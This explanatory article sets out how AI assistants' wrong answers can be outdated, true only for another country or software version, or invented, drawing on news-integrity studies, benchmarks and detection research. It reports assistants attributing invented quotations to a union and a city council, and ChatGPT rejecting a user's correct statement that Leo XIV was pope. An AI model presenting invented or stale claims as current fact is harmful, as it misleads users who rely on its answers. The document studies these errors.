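# How to tell outdated or mismatched language model answers from fabricated ones

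## How old information gets into a model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, following patterns from the large body of writing it was trained on. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on such models, and their wrong answers can have different origins. Some are invented, like a quotation that nobody ever spoke. Others used to be true, such as the name of a minister who has since left office, or are true only in a neighbouring country. People tend to call all of these "hallucinations", though the word suits only the inventions. Many checks that catch an invention will miss an answer that used to be true.

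In late May 2025, journalists at two European public broadcasters asked AI assistants "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on April 21, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle on May 28 still named Francis as pope. The Dutch broadcaster NOS got the same answer from Gemini on May 29 and from Copilot on May 30, although Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death.

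The question was part of a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organizations rated 2,709 answers to a common set of news questions and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them. The study's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), lists outdated information among the most common faults. It is hard to say how common, because the press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025), counts invented details and outdated information together in that 20%.

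DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's own account of the study, describes outdated answers on subjects other than the pope. Some named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. A month after Portugal held new legislative elections, Copilot was asked who had won and gave the 2024 result. The assistants did worst on facts that keep changing. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant faults in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

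An assistant can draw an answer from the model's weights, from documents it fetches when the question arrives, or from notes it stored in earlier conversations. Each goes out of date in a different way.

### The weights and their cutoff

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the words that come next in its training text. The weights stop changing when training ends. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. If a model's data end before April 2025, it can only name Francis as the current pope, however carefully a user words the question.

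The leading models of late 2026 have cutoffs some months in the past. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 for that model. The gap has sometimes been much wider. Google's *Gemini models* lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google last updated in November 2025. The gap also grows for as long as a model stays in service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of September 1, 2026, a cutoff of June 2026 and a promise not to retire the model before September 2027. By then its newest training data will be at least fourteen months old.

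A single cutoff date also makes a model's knowledge seem to end more abruptly than it does. Anthropic publishes a second date, the "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data at July 2025, but the reliable cutoff is February 2025. The model has some data from the five months in between but can't be relied on to have the latest facts from that period.

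Part of the reason is probably that people take time to write about an event. Suppose that writers name the pope equally often every month. Francis held the office for about 145 months, so a training set that ends one month after Leo's election would contain about 145 statements naming Francis for every one naming Leo. The real ratio for a pope would be far less lopsided because an election sets off a burst of coverage, but the sale of a small company sets off no such burst. Many older pages also use the present tense and carry no clear date. Ordinary training has no rule that a newer statement cancels an older one. It rewards the model for predicting whatever the text contains, and most of the text has the old name.

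Some recorded answers fit this account. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked models about offices and owners whose changes over time are recorded with dates. One was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small, old model with a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it answered Toshiba, but the owner by then was Sharp. Asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Tuchel, a former coach. Both answers were out of date before the training data ended. This does not prove that the number of older mentions was the cause, since the newer name may have been missing from the data altogether. Settling the question would require counting how often each name occurs there.

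### Documents and stored memory

The usual remedy for old weights is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program looks for documents relevant to the question, and the system places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. An assistant with web search retrieves documents from the web, while a company might use its own manuals and contracts. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, but it gives the model newer information to work from.

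Search makes outdated answers less common but doesn't eliminate them. The retrieved document may itself be old. Copilot's answer to a BBC question about bird flu described a vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. An answer can also be outdated when the document is current. In May 2025, a Gemini answer to Radio France treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might still happen, and cited a White House page that had the correct information. Yle's journalists also noticed that assistants often combine articles from different stages of a story into one account. Each sentence then has a source, but the account as a whole doesn't match the situation on any single day.

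Search can also bring in material from the wrong place. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, tested six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. But nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. English-language pages may give different figures from the local press.

A user's correction is also text in the prompt, and it can fail in the same way. The newspaper National Catholic Register reported in autumn 2025 that ChatGPT had rejected a user's statement that the current pope was Leo XIV. It replied that no such pope existed and that Francis was still pope as of October 2025. The month was right, but a model can use a date in the prompt only to work out how much time has passed, not what happened in that time. Other users who asked about the pope got the correct answer, so the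 error was intermittent.

All these cases date from 2025 and involve models that are now several generations old, but the problem persists. In a more recent test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed.

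Stored memory is the third place an answer can come from. Many assistants save notes from earlier conversations, for instance that the user lives in Lyon or works with version 2 of some software, and add them to later prompts. A note may be correct when the assistant saves it, but it doesn't update when the user moves. A search can find evidence that a public fact has changed, but nobody publishes corrections to private notes. If the user then asks for a good local dentist, the assistant will suggest one in the wrong city unless the user has mentioned the move and the assistant has replaced the old note instead of adding a second one.

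### Tools for examining an answer

Most methods for catching wrong answers use either the model's output or the numbers inside the model.

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, which is called sampling. The answers can differ because, at each step, a model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If ten runs name seven different birthplaces for the same footballer, at least six of the places are wrong and the model has no settled answer. If all ten runs name one town, many detectors treat the agreement as a sign that the answer is true. However, ten runs that all name Francis as the current pope would pass the same test, even though that answer is outdated.

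Other methods use a model's internal activations, also called hidden states. A model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and transforms that list through dozens of layers of arithmetic before it produces a word. The activations are the intermediate lists. Researchers can read them when they run the model themselves, but someone who uses a commercial assistant over the internet normally sees only the text, which limits where these methods can work.

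A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations, for instance whether a fact has changed since the training cutoff. The common linear form is short enough to write out:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The function σ then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that give high scores to examples with the property and low scores to those without it. The test has to use different facts from the training, because a probe might simply memorize the label of a fact it was trained on. Elbadry and colleagues therefore put all the questions about a given fact in either the training set or the test set. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the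 information, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case the detector should flag gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case it should not. Suppose a detector gives three outdated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three current answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The outdated answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The drift probe of Elbadry and colleagues reached between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model.

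AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers are outdated, and a detector at some threshold catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it finds 40 outdated answers and raises 95 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when an answer is flagged. An extra web search does little harm, but refusing to answer would withhold 95 answers that were fine.

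### Why the kind of error matters

The model needed a newer source to answer the pope question. Its answer had been correct for twelve years, and any news page from mid-May 2025 would have been enough to correct it, provided the model used the page.

Perplexity, another assistant, gave the BBC an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. The answer included quotations attributed to the Unite union and the city council that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. A newer source would not have fixed the answer, because the quotations were never accurate. The assistant should have checked them against the articles or left them out.

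Full Fact found another kind of error in answers to questions where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. Several chatbots gave one nation's rule as if it applied in all four. Such an answer may be up to date and well sourced but still give a resident of Cardiff the rule for England. The assistant can avoid this by asking where the user lives or saying which nation the rule applies to.

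A system that treats every error as an invention will tend to abstain, or decline to answer. Assistants in the EBU study rarely did so, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. If they had been more willing to say "I don't know", they might well have left out the Birmingham quotations. Abstaining would have been a poor remedy for the error about the pope, even if the model had shown some doubt, because the user would have gone without an answer that one current page could supply.

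## What separates an outdated answer from a fabricated one

A dated list of every correct answer a question has had helps to tell outdated answers from fabricated ones. For "Who is the pope?" the latest entries are Benedict XVI (2005 to 2013), Francis (2013 to April 2025) and Leo XIV (since May 2025). A wrong answer is outdated if it matches an entry from before the reference date, which is the date for which the answer has to be right, and fabricated if it matches no entry. For a reference date in June 2025, "Francis" is outdated, and "Sixtus VI" is fabricated because no pope has had that name.

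In symbols, let a(t) be the correct answer at date t, T the reference date and x the model's answer:

- x is correct if x = a(T).
- x is outdated if x ≠ a(T), but x = a(t) for some t before T.
- x is fabricated if x ≠ a(t) for every t.

Some wrong answers are neither outdated nor fabricated. "Francis" is wrong for the pope in 2010, but it matches a later entry. An answer that matches no entry may be true of another country or software version, which makes it mismatched rather than fabricated.

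Anyone can apply the definition to a commercial assistant without seeing inside the model, because they need only the answer and the list. But the definition doesn't capture how the model produced the answer. A model can give an old answer by luck, and it can repeat a falsehood that other people made up.

### Five categories by training cutoff

Elbadry and colleagues compare answers with a dated history in this way, and also take the model's training cutoff into account. They say that a fact has drifted if the correct answer at the cutoff differs from the correct answer on the later date when they copied their data. A fact can drift for a model that never learned the old answer. Their five categories, with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, are:

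- Stable-correct: the fact has not drifted and the answer is right. The model named Carney for the Bank of England in 2014.
- Anachronism: the fact has not drifted, but the answer names a holder who had left before the cutoff. Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook is an example.
- Stale-recall: the fact has drifted, and the answer names a holder who had left before the cutoff, as with Tuchel at Paris Saint-Germain.
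- Obsolete-current: the fact has drifted, and the answer names the holder at the cutoff. The model named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Shapiro held the office.
- Confabulation: the fact has drifted, and the answer matches nobody in the recorded history. The model named Bilić as the coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, when the coach was Jelavić.

The paper illustrates the scheme with the question of who coaches a team in 2026. A coached the team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since then. D never coached it.

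| Answer | Model with a 2022 cutoff | Model with a 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stale-recall | Anachronism |
| B | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| C | Correct, but outside the five categories | Stable-correct |
| D | Confabulation | Wrong, but outside the five categories |

For the model with the 2022 cutoff, the correct answer changed after the training data ended, because B was the coach then and C is now. B is the best answer that data could support, since A had left two years before it ended. For the model with the 2024 cutoff, C became coach before the data ended, so the correct answer has not changed since and the model had a chance to learn it. The wrong answer "B" therefore has a different likely explanation in each model.

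An answer is "obsolete-current" if it was correct when the model's training data ended but has since become outdated. This is the everyday case, though "stale-recall" sounds like the name for it. A stale-recall answer was already outdated when the data ended. If a model's data ended in early 2025, naming Francis as the current pope is now obsolete-current, while naming Benedict XVI is stale-recall. The paper's direct test of telling outdated answers from fabricated ones uses only stale-recall answers, so its results may not apply to obsolete-current ones.

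Sorting answers this way requires complete histories, which earlier collections of dated questions lacked. Elbadry and colleagues took them from Wikidata, an open database connected with Wikipedia, as it stood on April 27, 2026. They chose four roles whose holders change often and whose dates Wikidata records: heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. This gave them 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts, each about a single year between 2010 and 2026. They kept only years in which one holder had the role from beginning to end, so that every question has a single right answer. This rule would exclude a question about the pope in 2025. It also leaves out the months just after a change, when many outdated answers appear.

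The six models tested on the questions had 2 to 9 billion parameters (weights) and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

The categories were very unequal in size. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has the earliest cutoff, gave 190 stale-recall answers, 165 obsolete-current ones and 864 confabulations. Qwen-2.5-7B, with a cutoff in June 2024, gave only 18 stale-recall and 19 obsolete-current answers, so any finding about its outdated answers rests on very few cases. For every model, the largest group lies outside the five categories and consists of wrong answers, other than anachronisms, about facts that had not drifted. Most of these are probably names that match nobody on record. They make up 46% of all answers from Llama-2 and 76% from Qwen-2.5. Elbadry and colleagues used this group to balance their training data but did not analyze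 it separately. When asked about obscure clubs and companies, these small models seem to have given a name with no basis in the record more often than one that used to be right.

### Answers that are hard to place

A model that knows nothing about a football club may still name one of its former coaches by chance. If it picks at random from 40 wrong names, eight of which belong to former coaches, one guess in five will look like an outdated answer. If a model that remembers a former coach always gives that name, it is five times as likely to name a former coach as a model that guesses. By Bayes' rule, a former coach's name in the answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model remembered it by five. If memory and guessing seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of memory rises from 50% to 83%.

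A wrong answer that used to be correct is stronger evidence of memory when many other wrong answers are plausible. If a company has had one previous owner but a thousand firms could pass for one, a guess would rarely name the previous owner, so a match is strong evidence that the model remembered it. But both major parties have controlled the US Senate before, so a wrong answer that names either one matches the history whether the model remembered it or guessed.

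The list can also be wrong. A caretaker coach who served for three weeks may be missing from Wikidata, so a model that remembers the name correctly appears to have invented it. The same happens when the model uses a nickname or a company's former name that the matching program doesn't recognize. *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021) reports both problems in Wikidata histories matched with text. Some entries were wrong, and some answers went unrecognized because the text used another form of the name. Human reviewers checked the dataset's examples.

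Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that a missing entry or an unrecognized name can cause a real answer to be counted as a confabulation. Their program first looks for an exact match, then for a match on the important words, then on the last name, and finally on single words. If a match is ambiguous, the program records none, which raises the confabulation count. Matching on last names can cause the opposite error. If a model names a son who never ran the family firm, the program may match him to the father who did and count an invented answer as outdated.

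Even their example of a confabulation is open to doubt. Slaven Bilić, a well-known Croatian coach, managed Lokomotiv Moscow from 2012 to 2013. If he is the Bilić in the model's answer, the model may have confused two clubs with similar names rather than invented an appointment.

Answer keys also need updating. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. According to its answer key, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that Thailand decriminalized the drug after the set came out, then reversed course. Between those changes, a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer. An outdated answer can also become correct again. A model whose data ended in 2020 would name Donald Trump as the current US president, which is correct in late 2026 only because he returned to office.

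Longer answers can mix old and new facts. An answer might say that Friedrich Merz is Germany's chancellor and Christian Lindner is its finance minister. Merz took office in May 2025, about six months after Lindner left. The first claim is current and the second is outdated, but no government ever had both men in those posts. A single label for the whole answer would hide this. Bang and colleagues grade long answers by splitting each sentence into separate claims and checking them one at a time. The same method works with dated histories, but someone also has to check whether the claims were ever true at the same time. Elbadry and colleagues have so far tested only short answers and list mixed ones as future work.

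Slightly wrong numbers are similarly hard to classify. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of answers based on the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. Two thirds of the entries that experts confirmed as hallucinations misstated a numeric threshold, or the strength or logic of a recommendation, without inventing the content. A slightly wrong threshold could be a slip or the correct figure from an earlier edition, and checking that edition is the only way to tell. Of the 606 flagged instances, the audit classified 284 as true hallucinations, 37 as version mismatches and 235 as errors by the automatic checker.

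By the definition above, an answer that repeats a popular misconception, such as a false saying that appears on thousands of web pages, is fabricated. The label applies because the saying was never true, even though the model did not make it up. Since the label doesn't identify who invented the saying, a researcher has to look at the training text to find out.

### Tracing an answer to training text

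*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for passages that also appear in its answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The data for the largest model it supports contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

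The tool is fast because its developers build an index in advance. The index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, as a dictionary sorts its entries, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading the whole collection. For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of text starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones and keeps those that are long and contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' test, it keeps 23 runs. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how closely their words match the conversation. In that test, the search took about four and a half seconds.

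Suppose an OLMo model answers that Toshiba owns Dynabook. A match in the training text might lead to a news article containing that sentence, often with the address of the original page, where a user could look for a date. If the article predates the sale to Sharp, the claim was once current and the model could have learned it. The index can also count phrases, so researchers could compare how often the training text links Dynabook to Toshiba and to Sharp.

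A match does not prove that the model took its answer from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The model may have learned the claim from other pages that word it differently. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but they require too much computation to run on trillions of training tokens.

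Finding no match proves even less, because OLMoTrace misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace still did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupted the exact match. A very short answer, such as the single word "Tuchel", would instead match a great many pages, most of them about something else.

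Tracing is most useful together with the dated history. If an answer appears in both the history and the training text, the model probably learned a fact that has since changed. If it appears in the training text but not in the history, the model may have picked up a misconception, or the history may have a gap. If it appears in neither, invention is the most likely explanation. However, outsiders can't trace answers for most commercial models, because the training data are secret. Elbadry and colleagues also lacked the training data for their six models, so they counted how often a fact appears with a date in Dolma, an open collection, instead.

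### Whether an outdated answer is a hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether to call an outdated answer a hallucination, because they compare the answer with different things. Bang and colleagues compare it with the model's training data and the text in its prompt, and call a conflict with either one a hallucination. They treat factuality, whether the answer is true of the world, as a separate matter.

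They illustrate this with questions about the most recent Summer Olympics. A model with a training cutoff in September 2023 names the Tokyo Games of 2021. This answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. "Cape Town" is a hallucination because the city has never hosted the Games. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the source.

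The argument for separating hallucinations from factual errors is that a model can remedy hallucinations by abstaining but needs newer information to remedy factual errors. Bang and colleagues also conclude that tests of current knowledge cannot measure hallucination.

Their definition is hard to apply when the training data are secret. They use questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have been trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that for popular question sets such as TriviaQA, researchers generally haven't established that the answers are in the training data. The definition is also lenient. An answer is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a false claim doesn't count as one if a single mistaken web page in that data supports it.

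The more common approach is to compare the answer with the world. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis reviewed 50 studies published between 2023 and 2025. They used a taxonomy by Huang and colleagues in which a "factuality hallucination" is any content that contradicts established knowledge or that nobody can confirm. Thirty-seven of the studies aimed to detect this kind. Flagging "Francis" as a hallucination in June 2025 would have been correct under the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues but a false alarm under that of Bang and colleagues.

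Some of these broader schemes count an outdated answer as a hallucination but distinguish it from an invented one. *HAD* (2025) separates contradicting a known fact from inventing one, and counts confusion between time periods as a contradiction. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) describes a scheme that classifies hallucinations by cause, with outdated knowledge listed separately from gaps in knowledge and faulty reasoning.

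Lee, Hsu and Chen (2024), in *LLM Hallucination Reasoning with Zero-shot Knowledge Test*, call a text aligned if the model has the relevant knowledge and the text agrees with it, misaligned if the model has the knowledge but the text departs from it, and fabricated if the model lacks the knowledge. To detect missing knowledge, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of the question and measure how much the model's predictions change. Adding noise to "pika", a real animal, should disrupt the model's predictions about rocky habitats, while adding it to a made-up animal name should change little because the model has no facts about that animal. On questions about various topics, the method identified 77% of fabricated answers from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters.

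By these definitions, a model that learned that Francis is pope and repeats it gives an "aligned" answer, the same label a correct answer gets. Lee and colleagues were not trying to find outdated answers, and their test does not check answers against the present state of the world. Their "misaligned" answers are also different from mismatched answers, which are true of another place, version or case.

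Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sort wrong answers by whether the model can give the right one. They ask each question six times. If the right answer never appears, they label the error as ignorance. If it appears only some of the time, they leave the question out. If it appears all six times, they treat the model as knowing the answer and ask again in a different setting, for example after showing it three wrong answers to other questions. In these new settings, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they were treated as knowing. Even a request to be factual could cause an error, as when Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

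Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual whatever problems the text contained. It corrected between 9% and 51% of the models' errors on questions whose answers they had learned. When the models had not learned the answer, the instruction helped in at most about 3% of cases.

Outdated answers can fall on either side of this division. If a model's training data ended before Leo's election, the answer "Francis" comes from ignorance. A model trained on text about the sale of Dynabook that still answers "Toshiba" may have the right name stored, and rewording the question might be enough to bring it out. The obsolete-current category of Elbadry and colleagues therefore consists mostly of errors from ignorance, while their anachronisms may include both kinds.

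"Confabulation" also has more than one meaning. Elbadry and colleagues use it for an answer about a fact that has changed over time, when the answer matches nobody on record. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for an error that persists however the user words the question. A model that always names Francis would be confabulating in the second sense but not the first.

Published scores inherit this confusion. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for language models, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines as

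hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 partly right, declines 20 and gives 25 wrong answers. Wrong answers then account for 25 of the 50 questions it didn't get fully right, a rate of 50%. The rate would be the same whether all 25 wrong answers were fabricated or 20 of them had been true a year earlier. In the second case, a search for current information could correct most of the errors.

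## Answers that are right for a different place, version or case

The right answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. For most people in the United States the tax year ends on December 31, while in the United Kingdom it ends on April 5. If a model tells a user in Leeds "December 31", the answer is mismatched, meaning that it is true under other conditions but not under those of the question.

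People leave many conditions besides the country out of their questions. Aspirin is a common treatment for fever in adults, but doctors avoid giving it to children because it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. An oven at 200 degrees will roast a chicken if the degrees are Celsius, but only keep it warm if they are Fahrenheit. Someone who asks where Michael Jordan studied may mean the basketball player or the computer scientist. A programmer who asks how to call a function may not say which version of the software they have installed.

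The earlier definition of an outdated answer used only a date. To cover these cases, let c be a whole set of conditions (date, country, software version and so on), a(c) the correct answer under those conditions, c* the user's own conditions and x the model's answer:

- x is correct if x = a(c*).
- x is outdated if x ≠ a(c*), but x = a(c) for some c that differs from c* only in having an earlier date.
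- x is mismatched if x ≠ a(c*), but x = a(c) for some c that differs from c* in something other than the date.

An outdated answer is a mismatched answer in which only the date is wrong. It is worth naming separately because it needs a different remedy, a newer source. Even the newest page about American taxes won't help the user in Leeds, who needs a page about British taxes.

The tax question shows how the verdict on an answer can change while the answer stays the same:

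| User's country | Verdict on "December 31" | Verdict on "April 5" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Correct | Mismatched |
| United Kingdom | Mismatched | Correct |
| Ireland | Correct | Outdated and mismatched |

Britain's tax year ends on April 5, and Ireland's did too until 2001, when Ireland moved to the calendar year. A model that gives April 5 as the end of Ireland's tax year could therefore be applying either the old Irish rule or the current British one. If the answer also mentions HMRC, the British tax authority, the model probably applied the British rule.

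The model's answer can also include the condition it depends on. "In the United States, the tax year ends on December 31" is true wherever the reader lives. It doesn't answer the question of the user in Leeds, but they can see that it doesn't apply to them. Without "In the United States", they might plan around the wrong date. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

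*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) treats a question as region-dependent if people in several regions could ask it and get different correct answers because local rules differ. Questions about speed limits, voting ages and prescription rules meet this test, but a question about the capital of a named country does not, because its answer is the same wherever the user lives.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NUGGETINDEX*, describe a search index that stores each fact with the period when it holds, a scope and a location. Before ranking the results, the system drops facts whose period doesn't cover the date of the question. Filtering by place would also require information about which country's rules the user needs, which is often missing, while the date is always available.

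### The same question in several places

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) is a dataset built on the idea that the answer to a question depends on the date or place. One of its examples is "Which COVID-19 vaccine was the first to be authorized by our government?" The answer is Pfizer's in the United States and AstraZeneca's in South Korea.

Zhang and Choi started from existing collections of questions and paid people to mark those whose answers depend on when or where someone asks. In one widely used collection, about 16.5% of the questions were of this kind. Few questions depended on place, because the people who built such collections had often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi therefore took questions that named a place, removed the name, and had workers supply the answers for up to two other places.

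They then graded each system twice, first against the answer for the requested place and then against the answers for all the places they had on record. Without being told the place, a system that searched Wikipedia scored 6.1% on the first count and 22.6% on the second. Nearly three quarters of the answers that were right for some place were therefore right for a different place from the one requested. When they added the place to the question, the scores rose to 25.0% and 30.7%, which narrowed the gap from 16.5 points to 5.7. Adding a date to questions about time did not help in the same way.

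The scores are weak evidence about current models, because the systems date from 2021 and the grading required nearly identical wording. Under that grading, even the researchers scored only 34% on a sample of the place questions. Grading each answer twice is still useful, because the second grade separates mismatched answers from those that are wrong for every place on record.

Later tests build the same comparison into multiple-choice questions. *MAPLE* (2026) leaves the country out of a question and gives four options, including one that is correct for the intended country and one that is correct for a different country. Human reviewers check both of these options. *CrossLex* (2026) covers 55 legal issues under the law of China, California and Germany, and includes wrong options that confuse one jurisdiction with another. If a model picks such an option, the test shows what kind of mistake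 it made.

### Which country a model assumes

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a place. The questions were about topics such as the legal drinking age and the emergency phone number, and the researchers had collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country.

Half of the models' responses in languages other than English included the US answer. Some overlap is expected, because the US answer is also the local one 26% of the time, by the researchers' calculation. For example, Indonesia's drinking age is 21 in the dataset, so "21" is a correct reply to a question in Indonesian.

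The difference between 50% and 26% overstates how often users got the wrong country's answer. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In another 8.7%, several answers were valid for speakers of the language, and the model chose the one that matched the US. One such response answered a question in Spanish with "911", which is right for Mexico but not for Spain, where the emergency number is 112. The US answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses, as when a model was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and gave the date for the American one.

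Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the questions with the place stated. More accurate models tended to give the US answer in a larger share of their remaining errors (a correlation of 0.49 across the models). This suggests that mismatched answers are harder to get rid of than other errors. It doesn't mean that more accurate models gave the US answer more often, because they made fewer errors overall.

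The language of a question also affects which country a model's answer applies to. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts on legal and administrative subjects, in English and Chinese, with no country named. When they told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the English responses used US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese responses used China's. The pattern held for models from both countries. Such answers may be wrong for a Chinese speaker in Canada or an English speaker in India.

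Much of this depends on telling the models to give a single answer. When the researchers added no instruction, the American models based only 29.2% of their English responses on US rules alone. Most of the other responses compared several countries or kept to general principles. The prompts were also bare phrases, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", which are more likely to get a general reply than a person's question about their tax bill. And because the prompts didn't come from real users, the study measured what models assume, not how often they mislead people.

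### Code for the wrong version

Programmers build software from libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and settings it offers. To replace part of an API, maintainers usually mark the old part as deprecated, which means it still works but triggers a warning, and remove it in a later version. So a line of code that is right for one version can fail in a later one.

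The version a user has installed matters more than the date. A laboratory that still runs a 2023 version of a library needs code for that version, even if that code is outdated for most programmers. Code based on the latest documentation would be mismatched.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems, each specifying a library version. In one, the model has to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the library Seaborn and adjust its smoothing. GPT-4o-mini used a setting called "bw", which that version had deprecated in favor of two new settings. The leading models of mid-2025 solved 48% to 51% of the problems. The library versions were released between 2014 and 2023, and most of the models had probably seen them in training. The models therefore failed mainly because they didn't pick the right version from several, and less because they lacked information.

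A failed test doesn't prove that the code was right for another version, since it may contain an ordinary mistake. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, dealt with this by running every program in three versions of Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. They gave 17 models 50 tasks and asked for code for each version in turn. The table shows how often three of the models' programs passed in the version requested:

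| Model | Version 0.43 (April 2023) | Version 1.3 (November 2024) | Version 2.0 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 (in the Codex coding tool) | 67% | 25% | 82% |

All three versions came out before these models' training cutoffs, but every model in the study did poorly on the middle one. When asked for version 1.3, GPT-5.4 in Codex wrote programs that passed 25% of the time when run in that version but 69% when run in version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz conclude that it often wrote newer code than requested. If so, an answer can be too new for the requested version as well as too old. However, the scoring may account for part of the gap, because a program that runs but triggers a deprecation warning does not count as a pass.

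Any such test needs a rule for deprecated code. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) reports a strict score and a lenient one that also counts deprecated functions as correct. When moving existing code to another version, one specially adapted model scored 50% on the strict measure and 80% on the lenient one. So about 30% of its programs worked but used functions that the maintainers had marked for removal.

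Models can keep using older methods even when they could have learned newer ones. *RustEvo^2* (2025) describes models writing Rust code in older ways, although the newer functions existed before their training cutoffs. When told about the change, one of these models used the new function correctly.

A model's code can fail even when the prompt describes the relevant library change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mostly small and old models descriptions of 270 changes to Python libraries. About three quarters of the programs used the change, and only 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. Only 16% of the programs that didn't use the change used the old function, so most of these failures were not outdated answers. Many of the others left out the required function altogether.

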